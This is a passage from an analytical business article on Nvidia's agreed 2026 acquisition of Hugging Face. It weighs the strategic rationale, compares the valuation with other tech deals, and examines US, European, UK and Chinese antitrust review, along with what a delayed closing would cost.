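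Nvidia may also have wanted to keep Hugging Face away from a competitor. Futurum Group points out that a cloud provider or AI lab with its own chips would value the Hub as much as Nvidia does. On CNBC, Becky Quick asked Huang whether he had paid $12.9 billion to keep it out of others' hands. He denied it, saying Nvidia paid that much because "that's what it's worth" and because open models mean so much to the company. Nvidia still needs antitrust approval for the deal, so he was unlikely to say anything else.

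The value of this defensive purchase depends on who the other bidders were. Salesforce, the only one named in press reports, doesn't sell AI chips and would have had little reason to push developers away from Nvidia's, whereas Google or Amazon would have had a strong reason. Without the remaining bidders' names, outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia prevented a real threat.

Two smaller benefits come up in several analyses:

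- Naveen Chhabra of Forrester, a research firm, told Axios that Nvidia will see which models and datasets are gaining popularity weeks before the technology press writes about them. Futurum Group thinks the warning could come months before the demand turns into GPU orders. The Hub already publishes download counts, though, so what Nvidia gains is mainly the detail about which customers are downloading and running what.
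- Nvidia scaled back DGX Cloud, its own cloud service, in 2025 after it caused friction with the big cloud providers. It has also promised to cover tens of billions of dollars of its customers' cloud commitments. State of AI suggests that Hugging Face could rent out capacity those customers don't use. But even ten times Hugging Face's present business would absorb only a small part of a commitment that large.

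### The case against

Critics of the deal argue that Nvidia is paying $11.9 billion for sales it would make anyway. Like the deal's supporters, they start from Nvidia's existing strength. Futurum Group notes that nearly every open model runs on Nvidia hardware, and critics say Nvidia doesn't need to own Hugging Face to keep it that way. A developer who downloads a model next year will probably run it on an Nvidia GPU whoever owns the site.

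Nvidia could try to win the remaining sales by favoring its own chips on the platform, but this could drive away the users who make Hugging Face valuable. INDmoney's *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* calls this the deal's central contradiction, because subtly favoring Nvidia's technology would benefit Nvidia but reduce the platform's value. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the fund company Founder ETFs, told Axios that staying neutral is what "retains the developers". State of AI is enthusiastic about the price, but says trust in the platform wouldn't survive the first hardware preference in its rankings.

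Nvidia has promised to support other companies' chips, but Techzine expects that it "will want to recoup its investment somehow".

Suppose, as an invented example, that the Hub influences $20 billion of chip purchases a year. If Nvidia already gets 90% of them, favoring its own chips can bring in at most another $2 billion, and it puts the existing $18 billion at risk. If Nvidia's share has fallen to 60%, it could gain up to $8 billion and has only $12 billion to lose. So Nvidia has little reason to break its promise while it dominates the market. The temptation grows if AMD's or Google's chips catch up, which is also when developers would most need a neutral platform.

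Survey data also weakens the claim that Hugging Face controls how companies get their models. Futurum Group cites ETR surveys of corporate technology buyers. Among companies that build their own AI applications, the share getting models through a hub or marketplace stayed at 27% to 29% over the past year, while the share going directly to a model developer rose from 37% to 47%. Use of Hugging Face as a development platform stayed around 14%. These surveys miss many of the researchers and startups on the Hub, and a company that deals directly with Mistral, the French AI developer, may still download the files from Hugging Face. Even so, Nvidia is paying for a channel that hasn't gained share among the customers with the largest budgets.

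Nvidia might have been able to get the same benefits for less. Each year, it could have given Hugging Face the $100 million reportedly requested from OpenAI, which is less than a tenth of the $1.19 billion annual return that the purchase price requires. Open models would have had their resources, Nvidia would have sold the chips to run them, and nobody would have doubted the platform's neutrality. This seems to me the best argument against the price. It fails only if Hugging Face was going to be sold anyway, and Huang says there were other bidders.

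The strategy also needs patience, and the executive who chose it has left. CNA's *Who is Colette Kress, the interim CEO replacing Jensen Huang at Nvidia* (2026) reports that Kress often pushed back against Huang's riskier AI bets. Kerravala, who thinks Nvidia can run well without Huang in the short term, says it hasn't yet shown who decides its long-term direction. A new chief executive will inherit a platform whose costs show up in the accounts but whose benefits barely do. Cutting its budget or charging more for it would improve the figures quickly but undermine the reason for buying it.

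Nvidia can probably earn its return if it keeps the Hub neutral and open models grow faster as a result, because most of the new computing would run on its chips even if it didn't steer users toward them. If Nvidia gets 80% of that spending, Hugging Face's users would have to spend $2 billion a year more on chips than they would have under another owner for Nvidia to earn that return. That is a small amount in this market, so the price is defensible, but the case depends on growth that nobody can measure. A plan to recover the money by favoring Nvidia's own chips would be much harder to defend.

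### Comparable deals

Other technology deals give some idea of what buyers pay for similar assets:

| Buyer and target | Year agreed | Price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and GitHub | 2018 | $7.5 billion | The main site for sharing code |
| Nvidia and Mellanox | 2019 | $6.9 billion | A maker of networking equipment |
| Nvidia and Groq | 2025 | About $20 billion | A technology license and key staff |
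| Stripe and OpenRouter | 2026 | Over $7 billion | A service that routes requests to AI models |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | 2026 | $11.9 billion | The main site for sharing open AI models |

OpenRouter is the best comparison for the revenue multiple because Stripe agreed to buy it only weeks earlier, when market sentiment was the same. State of AI cites Axios, which found a price above $8 billion in Stripe's letter to investors, and The Information, which estimated OpenRouter's annualized revenue at about $140 million. Stripe is therefore paying 50 to 57 times revenue or slightly more. At those multiples, Hugging Face would cost between $7.5 billion and $8.6 billion, so Nvidia is paying roughly 40% to 60% more per dollar of revenue than Stripe.

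State of AI argues that Hugging Face deserves more because services like OpenRouter rely on it. That may be true, but being essential doesn't guarantee revenue. OpenRouter takes a fee when customers buy credits, while most of Hugging Face's users pay nothing. The comparison also can't show that either price is sensible, because buyers may have been overpaying for AI companies in August 2026.

The multiple is unusually high for Nvidia, which paid only about 5 times revenue for Mellanox. At that multiple, Hugging Face would cost $750 million. But Mellanox was an established manufacturer with a large business, and Nvidia could expect to earn back much of the price from Mellanox's existing products.

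GitHub, which Microsoft bought, is the most similar type of business to Hugging Face. It was also a site where developers shared their work, and Microsoft also promised to keep it open. State of AI says the purchase "aged fine". Futurum Group says Microsoft mostly kept that promise, since GitHub still works with other companies' tools and never tied developers to Microsoft's cloud. But GitLab, a rival, has built its 2026 marketing on years of complaints that GitHub has become less reliable and less independent.

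Futurum Group also doubts that Nvidia has as much reason to stay neutral as Microsoft had after buying GitHub. Microsoft was competing with Amazon and Google for GitHub's developers and couldn't risk annoying them, while Nvidia already dominates its market. I think this is only partly right, because a dominant company also has less to gain from favoring itself. Microsoft also had less to earn back, because GitHub cost about a third less than Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face.

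Some accounts call Hugging Face Nvidia's largest acquisition and others call it the second largest, depending on whether they count the Groq deal. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion for a license to the technology of Groq, an AI chip startup, and hired many of its people, including its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026) describes the agreement as non-exclusive, so Groq can license the same technology to others. Analysts at Wells Fargo concluded that the deal was effectively an "acqui-hire", a deal whose main purpose is to hire a company's staff, according to Financial Modeling Prep's *Wells Fargo reiterates overweight on Nvidia after Groq licensing clarification*.

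Semafor and Estrada count Groq as a deal and rank Hugging Face second. Among purchases of whole companies, Hugging Face ranks first, well ahead of Mellanox. Both rankings are fair, though Mellanox remains Nvidia's largest completed purchase of a company until the Hugging Face deal closes. The failed Arm purchase would have been larger than any of them.

Nvidia's Groq deal is a poor guide to what Hugging Face is worth, because Nvidia was buying chip technology it could use in its own products. The same is true of its $6 billion agreement in August 2026 with Poolside, a developer of open-weight models. The deals do show how much Nvidia will spend to strengthen its position in AI. It committed about $26 billion to Groq and Poolside in less than a year without buying either outright.

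### What Nvidia can afford

The purchase price equals about nine days of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ended October 25. Nvidia spent $28.1 billion on share buybacks and dividends in that quarter, more than twice the price of Hugging Face. Its board has approved another $227.3 billion of buybacks.

Nvidia has invested far more in other AI companies. Kress said in August that it had put nearly $50 billion into labs developing advanced models, which she called "a small fraction" of the cash it expected to generate. Some of that money went to companies trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, so spending about a quarter as much on open models by buying Hugging Face is a fairly cheap hedge.

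Futurum Group says the deal's small size makes it easier to justify trying. The risk is small, since Nvidia could lose the whole $11.9 billion, or nine days of revenue, and its stockholders would hardly notice. But Nvidia's wealth doesn't make the purchase a good investment. The company could have returned the money to its stockholders instead, and if it spent this much on every plausible idea, it would soon waste a lot.

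Comparing the deal with a share buyback is a more useful test. At Nvidia's late-August value of $5.1 trillion, $11.9 billion would have bought about 0.23% of its shares, leaving each remaining stockholder with a slightly larger part of the company. To do as well for them, Hugging Face has to raise Nvidia's net income by about 0.23%, or around $610 million a year at the October quarter's pace.

That is only about half of the $1.19 billion in the earlier calculation, because Nvidia's shares were earning about 5% of their price a year, not 10%. But if Nvidia's profits grow by 75% next year, in line with its revenue forecast, the shares it could have bought back will earn 75% more too, and Hugging Face will have to contribute almost $1.1 billion a year to match them.

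## What could delay, change or stop the deal before it closes?

Regulators are the main threat to the deal. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would harm competition in AI, and authorities in Europe and China could review it too, even though Hugging Face earns little money there. Regulators are more likely to delay the deal or attach conditions than to stop it. Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive in November doesn't release the company from the contract.

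### How US merger review works

US law forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. Companies must notify the government before completing most deals worth more than about $130 million, and then wait:

1. Both companies send forms and internal documents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). One of the two agencies takes the case.
2. The companies can't close for 30 days, while officials read the documents and call customers and competitors. If officials do nothing, the companies can close when the period ends. A buyer that wants to give them more time can withdraw its filing and submit it again, which restarts the 30 days.
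3. If officials still have doubts, they issue a "second request", a demand for far more documents and data. The companies can't close until they have complied and another 30 days have passed. Complying usually takes months.
4. The agency then clears the deal, negotiates a settlement or sues.

The Justice Department has to persuade a federal judge to block a merger, but a lawsuit can still take a long time. Hewlett Packard Enterprise agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper Networks, a maker of networking equipment, for about $14 billion. The department sued a year later and settled in June 2025, and the deal closed almost 18 months after signing.

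A settlement lets the buyer go ahead under conditions that a court can enforce. When Google bought ITA in 2011, rival flight search sites depended on ITA's software, so the Justice Department required Google to keep licensing the software to them for five years and to keep their confidential data away from its own flight search staff. Similar terms would suit Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face.

### The stage this deal has reached

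The Justice Department is known only to be asking questions about the deal. As of October 29, it had not publicly issued a second request or challenged the deal, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Neither the department nor the companies appear to have announced any further step by early December.

This silence is only weak evidence that the review is going smoothly, because the department doesn't normally announce second requests. Companies often disclose them to their stockholders, but Nvidia has treated this deal as too small to require much disclosure, and Hugging Face is private.

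The department has quite likely already issued a second request, unless the companies filed late. They haven't published their filing date, but if they filed on September 30, four weeks after signing, the first 30 days would have ended on October 30. Withdrawing and refiling would have moved the deadline to about the start of December. By now the department would have had to issue a second request or let the deadline pass. If it had let the deadline pass, Nvidia would have had good reason to announce that the US review was over, and it hasn't done so.

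A second request could delay the closing past the period Nvidia gave for it. US merger investigations that reach this stage have taken about a year on average in recent years. A year from signing would be September 2027, two months after that period ends.

### What the Justice Department is asking

Reuters revealed the inquiry on October 28, citing two unnamed sources. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that officials are asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" by owning the platform, and whether it could use that position against its rivals. They are also asking how the deal might affect Hugging Face's competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, so those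 depend on Reuters' sources.

Nvidia and Hugging Face compete very little. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* points out that Hugging Face also sells AI infrastructure, but that business is tiny next to Nvidia's. The concern is that Nvidia would own a service its rivals rely on. It might steer users toward its own chips and learn its rivals' plans. For popular models to run well on a new AMD chip at launch, AMD may have to show Hugging Face's engineers how the chip works months earlier. AMD would be reluctant to do that if those engineers worked for Nvidia.

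American judges have often rejected cases of this type. The Justice Department failed to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner in 2018, and the FTC failed to stop Microsoft from buying the game publisher Activision in 2023. Both buyers had made commitments to the companies that the deals might hurt. AT&T offered TV distributors arbitration over prices, and Microsoft signed ten-year contracts to supply its games to competing services, including one run by Nvidia. Nvidia could also offer AMD, Google and the cloud providers contracts that guarantee equal treatment on the Hub.

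Nvidia's public answer so far is more general. It declined to comment to Reuters, but it says the service will keep working with other cloud providers and chipmakers, as EconoTimes notes. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicted on the day of the announcement that this promise would become the central issue in the reviews. The promise helps Nvidia, but it also makes refusing awkward if officials ask the company to make it binding.

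The department declined to discuss the case, but told Reuters that it "will continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", which Stan explains is the White House's term for AI. The statement sounds friendly to the AI industry but doesn't indicate whether officials think the deal would advance AI or hold back Nvidia's competitors.

### The older investigation and the Groq deal

The department began investigating Nvidia under President Joe Biden, long before Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. According to GZERO Media's *All antitrust eyes are on Nvidia*, the investigation initially focused on an acquisition and rivals' complaints that Nvidia was abusing its market power. It now also covers Nvidia's investments and sales practices, including whether Nvidia pressured customers. The investigation has no deadline, and it could lead to a lawsuit over how Nvidia sells chips even if the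 department approves the Hugging Face deal.

Officials are also examining Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq. The companies never filed it for merger review, and Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq* says the department wants to know whether they chose a license to avoid that review. The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to reverse the agreement, according to a New York Times report that PYMNTS cites. The maximum fine for failing to file is a little over $50,000 a day, so a full year of fines would cost Nvidia about $20 million, or roughly 20 minutes of revenue.

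These inquiries can still affect the Hugging Face review, because officials have to predict how Nvidia would behave as its owner. Two matters described by 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, are especially relevant:

- Officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors. If it did, they would have more reason to fear that it would use Hugging Face in a similar way.
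- In 2025 Nvidia bought SchedMD, whose open-source software assigns jobs to the processors in many supercomputers. It promised to keep access open there too. Officials can therefore check how Nvidia has treated people who use that software with competitors' chips.

An investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing, and career staff often continue investigations when the administration changes. But Nvidia's promises about Hugging Face will be easier to believe if it has kept similar promises.

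Nvidia may also be adding to its difficulties by pursuing Reflection AI, a developer of open models. According to Stan, Nvidia is in talks to take over the company or increase its investment in it. If Nvidia owned both Reflection and the main site for sharing open models, it would have a reason to favor its own models as well as its chips.

### Reviews outside the United States

Most countries use a company's local sales to decide whether a merger needs approval. Hugging Face's sales are small, so the deal needs few approvals, but several authorities can ask to examine a deal anyway, which lawyers call "calling it in".

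| Authority | Is approval required? | Can it intervene anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Almost certainly not | Yes, if a member country refers the deal |
| Germany and Austria | Possibly, because of the high price | Yes, if the price rule applies |
| France | Not under merger law, but possibly under foreign investment rules | Through a referral or an abuse case |
| United Kingdom | No, because filing is voluntary | Probably |
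| China | Almost certainly not | Yes |

The Commission automatically reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies each have sales of more than €100 million in the European Union. Sacra estimates that Hugging Face's worldwide revenue was running at only about €70 million a year at the end of 2025.

The European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli maker of software for managing AI chips, even though Run:ai had almost no revenue. Italy had required the companies to file the deal for review, then referred it to the Commission. Italy can require a filing when the companies' worldwide sales exceed €5 billion and it sees a concrete risk to competition, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:ai referral*. Nvidia alone sells that much in about four days. The companies then have 30 days to file, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority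 refers to the Commission the Nvidia/Run:ai acquisition*.

EU countries other than Italy could also start this process. In *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*, Boyce (2026) counted nine EU countries that had call-in powers in June and 12 more that were due to get them. Most of the nine had used them only once. Hugging Face is a more obvious candidate for a call-in than Run:ai was, because it costs 17 times as much and thousands of European companies use it.

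Nvidia is challenging this route in court. In January 2025 it asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision to take the Run:ai case, even though the Commission had approved that deal without conditions (Weil, *Catch me if you can*). Nvidia argues that Italy's powers are too loosely defined and discretionary, according to the official notice on EUR-Lex. At the hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia hadn't contested the call-in in Italy's courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). The court still hadn't ruled in June.

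Winning that case could hurt Nvidia, because countries that couldn't refer deals to the European Commission could still review them separately. Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, warned that several countries would then examine the same merger at different times. Nvidia might have to satisfy four or five authorities instead of one.

Germany and Austria have rules for deals in which the price is high but the target earns little. They can require a filing if the target has substantial operations in the country. The price of Hugging Face is far above both limits (€400 million in Germany and €200 million in Austria). It is less clear whether its users there count as substantial operations, but Nvidia's lawyers would probably rather file than risk missing a required filing.

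France has the strongest political interest. Ossowski (2026), in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*, expects regulators in Paris and Brussels to examine the deal closely, partly because the founders are French and half of the employees work in Paris. French merger law is unlikely to apply, since Hugging Face would need French sales of at least €50 million. But a buyer from outside Europe may need the economy ministry's permission to take control of a French business that develops sensitive technology, and AI can qualify. The ministry could, for example, ask Nvidia to keep research jobs in Paris.

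France's competition authority is separately investigating Nvidia's conduct in the chip market and said in July that it had almost finished (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). A decision against Nvidia wouldn't block the purchase of Hugging Face. However, Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail* points out that some European authorities have investigated small mergers as possible abuses of a dominant position. A finding that Nvidia is dominant would make such an investigation easier.

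Britain's competition authority can investigate a deal if one company has at least a third of a UK market and large UK sales, and the other has some connection to the country. Nvidia probably meets that test in AI chips. The authority can open an investigation up to four months after a deal closes, so buyers in large deals often approach it early.

China's response is the hardest to predict. Hugging Face's website has been blocked there since 2023, and its Chinese sales must be far below the level that requires a filing, about $110 million a year. But China can demand a filing anyway. It did so when Qualcomm bought Autotalks, an Israeli chip company, and opened an investigation in October 2025 after Qualcomm closed the deal without filing. China already accuses Nvidia of breaking the conditions it set for Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox. Chinese developers also publish many of the Hub's most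 popular models, so the government has an interest in who owns it.

### How long Nvidia's earlier deals took

The last column of this table shows when the Hugging Face deal would end if it took as long as each earlier one:

| Deal | Signing to end | Outcome | Same length for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run:ai (2024) | 8 months | Closed without EU conditions | Early May 2027 |
| Mellanox (2019–2020) | 13½ months | Closed with Chinese conditions | Mid-October 2027 |
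| Arm (2020–2022) | 17 months | Nvidia gave up | Late January 2028 |

Only the Run:ai timetable fits Nvidia's forecast. According to ANSA's *EU to assess Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai* (2024), the Commission agreed to take that case at the end of October 2024, six months after Nvidia announced the deal. Nvidia filed on November 15, and the Commission approved the deal five weeks later after finding no competition concerns, according to EU Reporter. Deciding who would review the deal took most of that time. If a European country called in the Hugging Face deal in spring 2027, even a quick and favorable review could push the closing past June.

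Nvidia's failed bid for Arm is a worrying precedent for this deal. Like Hugging Face, Arm was a neutral supplier to almost the whole industry, and Nvidia promised to keep serving everyone. Britain's competition authority decided that promises about future behavior weren't enough. The FTC sued in December 2021, almost 15 months after Nvidia signed the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later without a trial.

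But Nvidia's rivals needed Arm much more than they need Hugging Face. Qualcomm and Apple had built their phone chips around Arm's designs, and replacing those designs would have taken years. AMD can publish instructions for its chips on its own website, and a developer can upload a model to another site the same day. That makes it harder to argue that Nvidia could cripple a competitor by owning the Hub, so a settlement is more likely here than it was for Arm.

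### Huang's resignation

Colette Kress has been Nvidia's interim chief executive since Huang resigned in November 2026.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have changed its closing date or its promises since then. It listed the acquisition among the quarter's news in its November results, but doesn't seem to have repeated the detailed neutrality commitments that Huang published under his own name. A short statement from Kress would be easy to make and would reassure users and regulators.

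The contract binds Nvidia even if its managers leave, so a new chief executive who thought the price was too high couldn't simply cancel. Elon Musk tried to withdraw from his $44 billion purchase of Twitter in July 2022, three months after signing. Twitter sued to enforce the contract, and he bought the company in October at the full price.

A change of leadership can still affect how hard Nvidia fights for the deal. If the Justice Department demands strict conditions or sues, Kress or her successor will have to decide whether to accept the conditions, go to court or wait for the contract to expire. The undisclosed merger agreement probably limits that choice. 华尔街见闻 notes that Huang had a good relationship with President Donald Trump, who gave him a national science award. The site found no sign that Trump is involved in the investigation, so Huang's departure may not affect it.

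The founders of Hugging Face must also complete the sale if the conditions are met. Delangue said Huang's support for open models helped convince him. He will now be working for someone else, which is more likely to affect how long he stays than whether the deal closes.

### What a delay costs

Hugging Face's stockholders lose most from a delay, because the price is fixed and they have to wait for it. Money that arrives later is worth less, since its owner could have invested it in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payment that comes nine months late loses about 7% of its value:

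$11.9 billion ÷ 1.1^0.75 = $11.08 billion

| Delay | Loss at 10% a year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4% | $280 million |
| 6 months | 4.7% | $554 million |
| 9 months | 6.9% | $821 million |
| 12 months | 9.1% | $1.08 billion |

The right discount rate depends on the stockholder. At 4%, closer to what safe savings earn, a nine-month wait would reduce the payment's present value by only 2.9%, or about $345 million. A venture capital fund that expects high returns would use a rate well above 10%. Some merger agreements include a "ticking fee", which compensates sellers by raising the price for every month of delay, but Nvidia hasn't disclosed one.

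Stockholders also give up the company's growth while they wait. If Hugging Face's annualized revenue grows at 53% a year from the $150 million reported in August 2026, it will reach about $214 million at the end of June 2027 and $294 million nine months later. The purchase price would then be 40 times revenue instead of 56. Nvidia would get a larger company for the same money and could earn interest on the $11.9 billion in the meantime, but it would wait nine months longer for any extra chip sales Hugging Face brings.

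The wait is also hard on employees, because the retention program pays them nothing until the deal closes. Suppose an engineer has a $2.5 million award that vests evenly over four years from closing, and plans to leave at the end of 2029 regardless. A nine-month delay would cost that engineer about $470,000. The program gives employees a reason to stay until closing, but someone with a good offer from another AI company might leave before then.

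US law requires the two companies to operate independently until the deal closes, so Nvidia can't direct Hugging Face's engineers or set its prices. It can sell Hugging Face computing power, but only on normal commercial terms. Delangue agreed to sell because he thought the platform needed far more computing power and support than it could afford. A long review would leave Hugging Face paying for most of its growth itself and give customers who distrust Nvidia more time to look for an alternative.
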